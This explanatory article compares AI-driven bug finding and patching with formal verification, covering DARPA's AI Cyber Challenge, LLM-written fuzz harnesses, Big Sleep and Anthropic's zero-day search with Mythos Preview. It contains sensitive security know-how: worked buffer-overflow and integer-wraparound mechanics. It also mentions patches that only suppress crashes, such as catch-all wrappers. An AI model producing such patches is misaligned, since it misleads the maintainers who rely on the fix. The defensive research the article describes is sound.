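# Automated bug-finding and patching compared with formally verified software

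## What is the choice between patching old code and proving code correct?

Software vulnerabilities are bugs that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. Developers have two broad ways of dealing with them. In heuristic hardening, they find and fix individual bugs but cannot guarantee that none remain. In formal verification, they construct a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement for every permitted input. Hardening has been ordinary practice for decades. Formal verification took too much work for almost all software; the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years, according to the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*.

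The maintainers of a large body of old C code can keep patching it or try to have it proved correct. AI has made both easier. Language models now search old code for vulnerabilities and write patches for them, and in 2026 they also began to write proofs about ordinary libraries that weren't designed to be proved correct. A function of about ten lines can show the difference between the two approaches.

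### A worked example

This invented C function receives a message whose first byte gives the number of bytes that follow. It copies those bytes into a 16-byte buffer.

```c
void store_name(const unsigned char *msg, size_t msg_len)
{
    unsigned char buf[16];
    if (msg_len == 0)
        return;
    size_t n = msg[0];          /* first byte: how many bytes follow */
    memcpy(buf, msg + 1, n);    /* copies n bytes, however large n is */
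    use_name(buf, n);
}
```

A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, and the function never compares `n` with 16. When `n` is 17 or more, `memcpy` (the standard C routine for copying memory) writes past the end of `buf` and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. That can include the address where the program continues after the function ends, so an attacker who chooses the extra bytes may be able to take control of the program. This is a memory-safety error, which means a read or write outside the bounds or lifetime of a piece of memory. Such errors are common in C and C++.

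One way to find the mistake is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds each input to one entry point of a library. The harness for this function would be little more than the call `store_name(data, size)`. Random bytes would trigger the fault almost at once, because 239 of the 256 possible first bytes are larger than 16. The fault would not always cause a crash, because a single extra byte may land in unused space and the program may carry on as before. Engineers therefore fuzz a test version built with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when a memory-safety error occurs. If the input were the byte 17 followed by 17 more bytes, the sanitizer would halt the program at the `memcpy` line and report the overflow.

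The engineer now has one input that makes the function misbehave, and anyone can rerun it to confirm the fault. But the fault may not matter. If the only real caller of `store_name` already discards names longer than 16 bytes, the crash can happen only inside the harness. To guard against this, the procedure in FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* requires two independent reproductions of a crash before anyone reports it.

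A fuzzer that finds nothing gives even weaker evidence. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ different inputs of 18 bytes, and no fuzzer will try more than a tiny fraction of them. If `store_name` copied the name only when the message began with one particular four-byte code, random guessing would reach the faulty line about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Real fuzzers do better because they keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts of the program, but they still test only a sample of the possible inputs.

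Fuzzing also depends on an oracle, which is any rule or tool for deciding whether a program's behaviour on an input is wrong. The sanitizer is a good oracle for memory-safety errors. But if `store_name` copied the right number of bytes into the wrong customer's record, every write would stay in bounds and no sanitizer would stop the program. This would be a logic bug, in which software breaks the implicit rules of its own design. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Fuzzing can still expose some of them. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) describes an arithmetic error that fuzzing exposed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

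Once somebody has found the overflow, the obvious patch is a check just before the copy:

```c
    if (n > sizeof buf)
        return;
```

The crashing input is now harmless, and a reader can see that the function never writes outside the buffer. But the patch leaves a second flaw. If a message's first byte is 10 but only three bytes follow it, the value 10 passes the check, and `memcpy` reads seven bytes past the end of the message, which then go to `use_name`. If the program later sends the name back to the user, it may leak a password. A full repair must also compare `n` with `msg_len - 1`. Another round of fuzzing would probably expose the flaw, because sanitizers also catch out-of-bounds reads, but the patch would pass a test that used only the original crashing input.

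Rewriting the function in a memory-safe language such as Rust deals with both flaws in another way. The ordinary Rust version of the copy compares the length with the size of both pieces of memory while the program runs, and stops the program if the bytes do not fit. This prevents an attacker from overwriting memory, but anyone who can send the program a message can still make it stop, which shuts down the service. Rust programmers can also use unchecked operations in code they mark "unsafe", which *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes as a gap in the language's guarantee.

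A proof begins with a statement to be proved. For `store_name` it might read: for every message of at most 64 MB, every address *a* to which the copy writes satisfies buf ≤ *a* ≤ buf + 15. No proof of this exists for the original function, because the statement is false, and an attempt would break down at the copy, where the prover needs *n* ≤ 16 and has nothing to derive it from. For the patched function the argument is short:

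1. The program reaches the copy only if *n* ≤ 16.
2. The copy writes to the addresses from buf to buf + *n* − 1, or to none at all if *n* is 0.
3. Since *n* − 1 ≤ 15, every one of those addresses lies inside the buffer.

A proof that code handles messages correctly covers every possible message because its reasoning doesn't depend on any particular one. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says that testing makes "exists" claims, while formal verification makes "forall" claims. A fuzzer can show that a bad input exists, but showing that there are none requires a proof.

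The patched function satisfies this theorem but still reads past the end of short messages. The proof is valid, but the theorem covers only writes because the person who stated it forgot about reads.

### What a proof rests on

The specification is the statement to be proved, and it defines precisely what a program must or must not do. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems built around such a checker. Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

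A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on that has not itself been proved. For `store_name`, this includes the specification, the checker, and a mathematical model of how the computer behaves. If the proof is about the C source code, the base also includes the compiler, which translates that code into the machine instructions that run. An error in any of these can let the program misbehave despite the proof.

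Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that the checker doesn't help establish two of the assumptions, that the model matches the real program and that the specification expresses what people want. The model can differ greatly from the program. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol from the original research paper. Its model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such formal models scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

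Some errors in specifications are harder to notice. A theorem about `store_name` that began "for every message whose first byte is greater than 300" would be true of any function, because no byte exceeds 255. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar real case, in which a model had to formalize the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable.

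The program lean-zip provides an example of an error elsewhere in the trusted base. Ten AI agents wrote it as a new version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. (Functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, which is one reason lean-zip has others.) The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with fuzzers and sanitizers. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory-safety error in the program's own code. But it found a way to crash the part that reads archive headers, which the proofs did not cover, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

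The overflow in the runtime resembles the one in `store_name`. A 156-byte ZIP file contains a length field set to the largest 64-bit value. To calculate how much memory to reserve, the runtime adds 24 to that length, and the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads data into them as though the space were almost unlimited. Every Lean proof about a compiled program had assumed that this code was correct.

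### Open-source libraries and OSS-Fuzz

A function like `store_name` would rarely be used in only one program, because developers put such functions into libraries that other programs include. Many of the most common libraries are open source, so anyone may read, copy and reuse the code. One flaw in a compression or image library can therefore turn up in browsers, phones and servers from unrelated makers. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) calls open-source software the backbone of the apps, sites and services that make up the internet, and warns that weaknesses in it affect everyone who builds on it. The people who review and release changes to an open-source project are called its maintainers.

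OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched on 1 December 2016, is a free service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. A project supplies harnesses for its code, and Google's machines build the code with sanitizers, run it on generated inputs and report crashes to the maintainers. The service keeps testing the newest version, so it often catches a new bug within hours of the change that caused it, as Google reported after the first five months. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that more than 1,300 projects now take part, and that some still contain serious vulnerabilities after years in the programme.

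The collection has since become a standard testing ground for AI. Anthropic regularly runs its models against roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories and grades the worst crash each model can produce on a five-step scale. The harnesses are also useful for proofs, since each one already specifies an entry point and how to call it. A prover can try to establish for all inputs what a fuzzer checks for some.

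### Replacing a program or proving the one in use

Proved software can come from a verified rewrite or a proof in place. A verified rewrite is a new program, written and proved correct, that replaces an existing one. Examples are lean-zip and HACL*, a library of encryption routines written mostly in a language made for proofs and then compiled to C. Firefox and Linux both use code from HACL*, according to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. A proof in place is a proof about existing software, often about its compiled code, that leaves the software in use.

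A team that rewrites old code can choose a language and a structure that make the proof easier, but it then has to persuade people to switch. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the risk that nobody adopts the verified code among the main reasons verification has not spread. The new code also has to reproduce what the old program did. When engineers at Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, rewrote a piece of C in Rust, they fed the same inputs to both versions and compared the outputs. After correcting one mismatch, they saw no difference in 54,019 runs. These tests are good evidence that the two versions are equivalent, but they don't prove it.

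Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest proof in place so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work started from existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. For each of 239 entry points, the theorem is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The theorems hold for single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. They do not rule out other bugs in the same libraries. Some of the code also changed, because Claude patched the bugs it found along the way.

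Google DeepMind took a similar approach with the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, and one model of the processor then serves for programs in any language. But compiled code is more complicated to reason about, especially on the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of `strcmp`, the routine that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The version in a simple RISC-V library has 14 instructions, while the one that the usual Linux library selected on his team's x86 machine has 316, including 45 jumps.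 The team still proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program, assuming, among other things, that the processor is the same model as theirs and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Given such conditions, Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

People who work on software security disagree about whether patching will be enough. Some expect AI systems to find and fix bugs so easily that common software becomes safe enough without proofs. Others see patching as a stopgap until proofs are easy to produce, and Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* anticipates a time when security depends on proof instead of a race to patch the next vulnerability.

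## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show about autonomous finding and fixing?

The AI Cyber Challenge was the first large test of whether software can find and patch vulnerabilities in widely used programs without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which automatically finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on their own, according to *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

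DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Autonomous systems found, exploited and patched flaws in compiled programs, and competed by attacking one another's programs. They relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs that would lead a program down a chosen path. But the programs ran on an artificial platform with only seven system calls (the requests a program makes to its operating system), according to Team Atlanta, which won the later contest. Linux has hundreds of system calls. The older contest therefore didn't show whether machines could do the same job on real software. Some of its competitors returned for the AI Cyber Challenge. Theori (2025), a security company that finished third, has staff who were on Mayhem, the team that won in 2016. Another finalist, Lacrosse, entered an updated version of its earlier system,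 according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

### The rules of the final

The organizers chose 24 open-source projects, among them the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the Java library PDFBox. Most already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, and the organizers added the others to the service. They turned these projects into 48 scored challenges and hid 63 flaws in them, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Published vulnerabilities may be in a language model's training data, so most of the planted flaws were new ones modelled on old ones. Eight challenges contained no planted flaws and tested only whether a system could find real ones.

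In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search the whole code base. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. Up to eight challenges ran at once. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Apart from these services, its system had almost no internet access.

To claim a flaw, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", which was an input that reliably crashed one of the project's harnesses, not a mathematical proof. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also required the fault to be in the project, not the harness. A logic bug that never caused a crash would have earned no points.

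The organizers tested patches more strictly. They applied each one to the original code, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests, which the systems could not always run themselves. After the deadline, they ran the patched program on every crashing input that any team or the organizers had found for the same flaw. If any input still crashed the program, the patch had not fixed that flaw. For example, a patch to `store_name` that rejected only messages beginning with the byte 17 would have stopped one team's input but not another's that began with 200. The rules also barred patches that hide a problem, such as deleting every call that frees memory to remove a fault in how the program frees it. Reviewers checked the patches again after the round.

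Even so, when only one team had found a flaw, a patch for it might face very few crashing inputs.

A proof of vulnerability earned 2*t* points and a patch earned 6*t*, where *t* fell steadily during the challenge:

*t* = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A system could earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from a static analyser (a tool that looks for bugs without running the code) was correct. It could also submit a "bundle" pairing a proof with the patch for the same flaw. A correct pair earned half the combined value of its two parts, plus up to three points if the system also matched them to a warning. A system lost points for a wrong pairing. The organizers then multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of counted submissions that were correct.

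Suppose a system submitted a proof, a patch and a correct pairing halfway through a challenge, when *t* was 0.75. It would earn 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9 points. If half of its counted submissions in that challenge were wrong, the multiplier would reduce this to about 8.4. Wrong guesses therefore took away fairly few points as long as a good share of the guesses were right, and the teams disagreed about how much to guess.

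### How Atlantis worked

Team Atlanta won the competition with a system called Atlantis. The team's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handled a challenge.

For each new challenge, Atlantis started a manager program on separate machines so that a breakdown would not spread to other challenges. The manager compiled the project in several versions, listed its harnesses and divided the budget. After setting aside a small reserve for judging warnings, it spent a quarter of the language-model money on patching and split the rest equally between two bug finders, the general Atlantis-Multilang and a specialist for either C or Java.

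The C specialist ran several fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs between them. It also had language models write small programs that generated starting inputs. The Java specialist looked for calls to functions that attackers could exploit, such as those that build database queries, and steered its search towards them. Atlantis-Multilang relied more on language models, for example to work out the input format a harness required. It also needed fewer changes to how a project was compiled, so it was less likely to break. According to the team's incomplete logs, Atlantis-Multilang produced about 71% of the crashing inputs that passed verification.

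The manager reran every crashing input in a copy of the organizers' environment. For challenges that concerned a code change, it also ran each input on the old version and discarded any that crashed that version too. It then compared stack traces, which list the functions running at the time of a crash, to recognize inputs that triggered the same flaw. During the final, the bug finders produced 1,003 crashing inputs, of which 118 passed verification.

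The manager submitted each new proof immediately and sent it to the patching agents, which are language models that can use tools and try again when something fails. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these agents, with different designs. An agent looked up the relevant code and wrote a patch, and Atlantis rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and ran the project's tests. Atlantis stopped when one agent had a patch that passed. Rebuilding and testing a large project could take more than ten minutes, so the team could not generate thousands of patches and keep the best. Finally, the manager paired the patch with its proof and submitted them as a bundle.

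Atlantis could also write patches for suspected flaws without a crashing input, but Team Atlanta turned this function off. Atlantis used the crashing input to check its patches, and without one it had much less to check them against. Even with a crashing input, the check was imperfect. Team Atlanta gives the example of a Java patch that wraps the whole program in code that catches every error, which stops the crash without fixing the flaw.

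The team nearly disabled its own patching. Atlantis skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid "fixing" harnesses. Hours before the deadline, a test showed that the organizers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, so Atlantis would not have patched anything in them. The team corrected the line in time, and later found that the projects in the scored round did not have such names, so the mistake would have done no harm.

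### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Trail of Bits, a security company, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. The models wrote Python scripts that generated starting inputs for ordinary fuzzers, which did most of the searching. Four agents then handled patching in sequence, diagnosing the cause, choosing a strategy, writing the patch and analysing any failure. Buttercup checked each patch against up to 15 crashing inputs per sanitizer and never submitted a patch without a proof of vulnerability. The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected cheaper ones to be good enough for small, well-defined tasks. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, while spending less than two-fifths as much as Atlantis.

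Theori's system, RoboDuck, reversed this division of labour by relying mainly on language models, with fuzzing as a backup. RoboDuck first collected possible bugs by having models read the code, either one function at a time or several files together. It also ran Infer, a conventional static analyser, on C projects. About 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false alarms by Theori's criteria, and the models produced many false alarms too.

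RoboDuck filtered these reports in two stages. A model first estimated how likely each report was to be real, for about $0.001 per report. An agent then investigated the top 20% or fewer, for about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, this would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending all of them to the agent.

For each bug that survived, an agent tried to construct a crashing input. It first wrote a function that converted meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the bytes that the harness expected. It could then concentrate on finding values that would trigger the bug, using a debugger to check what the program did. Three language models worked on the same bug in parallel until one succeeded. Meanwhile, other agents worked on a patch, and when a crashing input was found, RoboDuck tested the patch against it.

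RoboDuck sometimes submitted a patch without having found a crashing input. Trail of Bits understood from interviews with the teams that Theori allowed up to two such speculative patches for every one backed by a crashing input. Three of the speculative patches were correct, so a language model can sometimes repair a flaw that it cannot trigger. But only 44% of RoboDuck's submissions were correct, and the accuracy multiplier reduced its score by 16.3 points. It finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup and would have come second without that reduction. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because RoboDuck wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Speculation may therefore not be the main reason for its low accuracy.

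### How many flaws the teams found and patched

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, presented the results in August 2025 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. According to his slides, the teams found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 22 of 59 and patched 15. The average time to a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

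DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68% for the same results. According to an editor's note, the organizers reviewed the contest and found that it had contained 63 planted flaws instead of 70. The teams still identified 54 flaws (86% of 63) and patched 43 (68% of 63). One sentence on the page mistakenly describes the second figure as the share of *identified* vulnerabilities that the teams patched, which would be 80% (43 of 54).

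Both figures also combine the work of seven systems. Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis, the best of them, with 43 vulnerabilities, the second-best finder with 41, and Buttercup with 28. A project that ran only one system should expect to find fewer than the headline figures.

Planting the flaws made it possible to count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software. Seven systems with a combined budget of almost $1 million missed nine of the 63 flaws and failed to patch another 11, leaving 20 that an attacker could still have used.

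DARPA reported that the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers of one project had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects, and 12 patches. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so these discoveries are important evidence that the systems can find both.

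### What the $152 figure measures

Carney put total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 was spent on language models and the rest on cloud computing. He said the cost per successful task was about $152. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The comparison with bounties is misleading, because a bounty usually pays for one new flaw. On Carney's slide, a "task success" was a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a judgement about a warning or a bundle, so one flaw could yield four successes for each of seven teams. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions that counted towards the score, which would put the cost at about $830 each. The larger number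 probably includes repeated proofs of the same flaw, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one planted flaw.

Cost per distinct flaw is a better measure. By DARPA's figures, the teams found 72 planted and real flaws and patched 54, at about $5,000 per flaw found and $6,600 per flaw patched. For planted flaws alone, the costs are $6,600 and $8,300. These costs are more than 30 times the advertised figure because each flaw is counted once, no matter how many teams found it or how many submissions they made for it.

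They also overstate what one careful user would pay, since seven teams paid to search the same code. The table below shows each team separately. The scores and spending come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of correct proofs and patches are calculated from their accuracy rates.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
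| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

For the three prizewinners, a correct patch cost between $1,600 and $3,300, including finding the flaw and all failed attempts. This is probably the fairest summary of what autonomous repair cost in mid-2025. It leaves out the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal, and the time maintainers would need to review the patches. The organizers had also made sure that most challenges contained a flaw. In code with fewer flaws, the same search would cost more per flaw.

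### What decided the scores

Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the systems' code and the organizers' database, conclude that reliability accounted for most of the differences in score. The leader of Team Atlanta directed the study, and its authors include members of two other teams and of the company that organized the contest.

One Wireshark challenge had 47 harnesses, each of which compiled to about 21 gigabytes, so a system needed about a terabyte of disk space to build them all. Buttercup and RoboDuck had been competitive, but one stopped scoring after the third of the final's seven phases and the other after the fourth, and the study suggests that full disks were the likely cause. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory early on and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug's system found almost as many flaws as Atlantis but lost most of its patch points because of an error in its submission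 code. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, without reporting an error.

The researchers ran standard tools on the same flaws under laboratory conditions to separate such accidents from the limits of the technology. Ordinary fuzzing, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The researchers then gave the crashing inputs to two patching agents, one of them Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code, and each correctly patched about half of the flaws. A system that combined only these standard methods and ran them reliably would have finished in the top three.

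Together, the contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and the researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system could read a code change that indicated roughly where to look. In others, the program reached the flaw only if the input met a condition that random changes almost never satisfy. For example, the program might first decompress the input, decode it or compare it with a text pattern. A model could read the code for this step and write an input that passed.

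Some of the failures had simple causes. A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only when the same input ran twice. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran the input only once and discarded a valid proof of the flaw. The networking tool shadowsocks had five separate overflows in one function, and several systems treated them as one flaw because the crashes looked alike.

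Other failures exposed limits in the methods. Triggering two flaws in curl required inputs that had passed through several cryptographic steps, and the language models made mistakes in those steps. In PDFBox, some inputs caused infinite loops. Once a fuzzer had found one, it kept running into the same loop and could not reach the flaws beyond it. These loops were also hard to fix, because a program that times out leaves little evidence of where the fault is. Four of the seven Java flaws that no system or laboratory tool patched were infinite loops.

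Patches could also be incorrect despite passing every check a system ran. According to the study, 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were incorrect, even though both teams tested patches against several crashing inputs.

### The systems after the contest

All seven teams had to publish their systems as open-source software. The contest versions were hard for others to use because they depended on large cloud installations and competition-specific formats. Trail of Bits released a smaller version of Buttercup that runs on an ordinary laptop and has spending limits suited to a single project (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025).

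DARPA and ARPA-H also offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix vulnerabilities in important real software. When the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The projects included Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000 in prize money, or $10,000 per vulnerability, but this doesn't show what the searches cost.

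The 83 discoveries are stronger evidence of practical value than the planted flaws, since they came from software in everyday use. But they don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other vulnerabilities the same projects contain. The teams also had to change their systems to work on real projects, because maintainers needed readable reports and the projects lacked the neatly prepared inputs used in the contest. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, where often only the compiled code is available.

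Operators of critical infrastructure have adopted the technology more slowly than open-source projects have. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, according to its researcher Tyler Nighswander. Some did not understand how such a system would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Some wanted to use it but could not get permission.

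## How do language models find bugs that fuzzing missed?

A fuzzer can miss a bug because none of its harnesses call the faulty code, or because they call it but never supply the rare input that makes it fail. Language models can help with both problems. They can write new harnesses that let an ordinary fuzzer reach code it could not test before. They can also work as agents that read the source code, look for a likely mistake and run the program to check. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did both, but the organizers had planted most of the flaws. Google and Anthropic have used the same methods on ordinary software, where the bugs are not known in advance.

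### Writing harnesses for untested code

Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using language models to write harnesses in August 2023. In an early trial on tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, the new harnesses raised the share of code that fuzzing reached from 38% to 69%. According to SecurityWeek, the team estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same, and several years to do it for all the projects in OSS-Fuzz.

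Google (2024) divides the work into the steps that a human developer would follow:

1. Draft a harness.
2. Fix any errors that stop it from compiling.
3. Run it and fix obvious mistakes in the harness itself.
4. Run it for longer and work out the cause of any crash.
5. Fix the vulnerability.

At first, the model only drafted harnesses and made them compile. The team gave it a short prompt with some examples, tried to compile what it wrote, and sent back any error messages so it could try again. By January 2024 this worked well in 160 projects, but in many others the model never produced a working harness.

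One cause was that the model made up details of projects it knew too little about. The team built an index of the code in OSS-Fuzz so that each prompt could include the real function definitions, data types, calls to the function from other code, and the project's existing tests. The team also had the model run its harnesses and examine the crashes.

A harness can compile and still be wrong, so it is important to run it. Suppose a harness passes a 10-byte message to the fully repaired version of `store_name` but gives its length as 100 bytes. The function may then read past the end of the message, and the sanitizer will report an error in `store_name` even though the mistake is in the harness.

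By November 2024 the model could do every step except fixing the vulnerability. Its harnesses had reached more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier fuzzing had not covered, across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. Fuzzers running the new harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One of these, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it.

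According to SC Media, most of the 26 bugs were out-of-bounds reads, and the model was always code-bison, a Google coding model that is weak by current standards. The fuzzer still did most of the bug-finding, and the model only had to connect it to code that people had not yet tested.

However, coverage is an imperfect guide to which bugs remain. An empty message and one containing a five-letter name together run every line of the original `store_name` without triggering its overflow. Google found a real example in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data. A person had already written a harness for one of its functions, but a harness written by the model exposed a new vulnerability in that function.

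### Agents that read the code and test a suspicion

In 2024 Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built Big Sleep, an agent that could browse a program's source code and run the program in a debugger. The agent found a memory-safety error in the SQLite database (Google Project Zero, 2024). The researchers chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a less serious flaw in it during the AI Cyber Challenge.

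The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and the developers' description of that change, then asked it to look for related mistakes that remained, instead of having it search all of SQLite without guidance. Attackers often exploit variants of flaws that developers have already patched, and a known mistake gives a model somewhere to start.

In the successful run, the agent, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, suspected that SQLite mishandled certain conditions in database queries. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test failed because it needed an optional component that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent searched the source code for a built-in component that could serve the same purpose and wrote a new query that used it. The query crashed SQLite, but because of a slightly different bug from the one the agent had been looking for. The agent's explanation of the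 bug was vague until it had a crash to examine, and then became precise.

SQLite normally identifies a column by a non-negative number, but uses −1 for a special column. One function did not handle −1 and wrote to memory just before a buffer. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

Fuzzing had missed the bug partly because the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the component that contained it, and another harness contained an older version of the function. The researchers then gave a fuzzer the right program and made sure that its starting inputs contained the necessary keywords, but it still found nothing in 150 processor-hours. Code coverage seemed to do little to guide the fuzzer toward the failing query.

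This was one bug, and the team thought at the time that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. In July 2025, Google Cloud reported a more directly useful result for defenders. Big Sleep and Google's threat-intelligence group had identified a critical SQLite vulnerability known only to attackers, who were about to use it.

By 2026, agents needed much less guidance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that a program's maintainers do not know about or have not fixed. Anthropic announced the Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers.

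The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. They prompted the agent with a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code as needed. It then reported either a bug, with instructions for reproducing it, or that it had found none.

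Claude first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that interpreted data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then searched for bugs, starting with the highest-rated files. Each agent concentrated on a different file, because many agents with the same prompt would find the same bug repeatedly. Another copy of Claude reviewed each report and filtered out faults that were real but affected almost nobody. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

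Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. The model produced 595 crashes in the two lowest grades of Anthropic's five-step scale, while the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced 250 to 275. Crashes in these grades are often not vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither earlier model did. OSS-Fuzz already fuzzes these projects continuously, so the results are good evidence that the model finds bugs that fuzzers miss.

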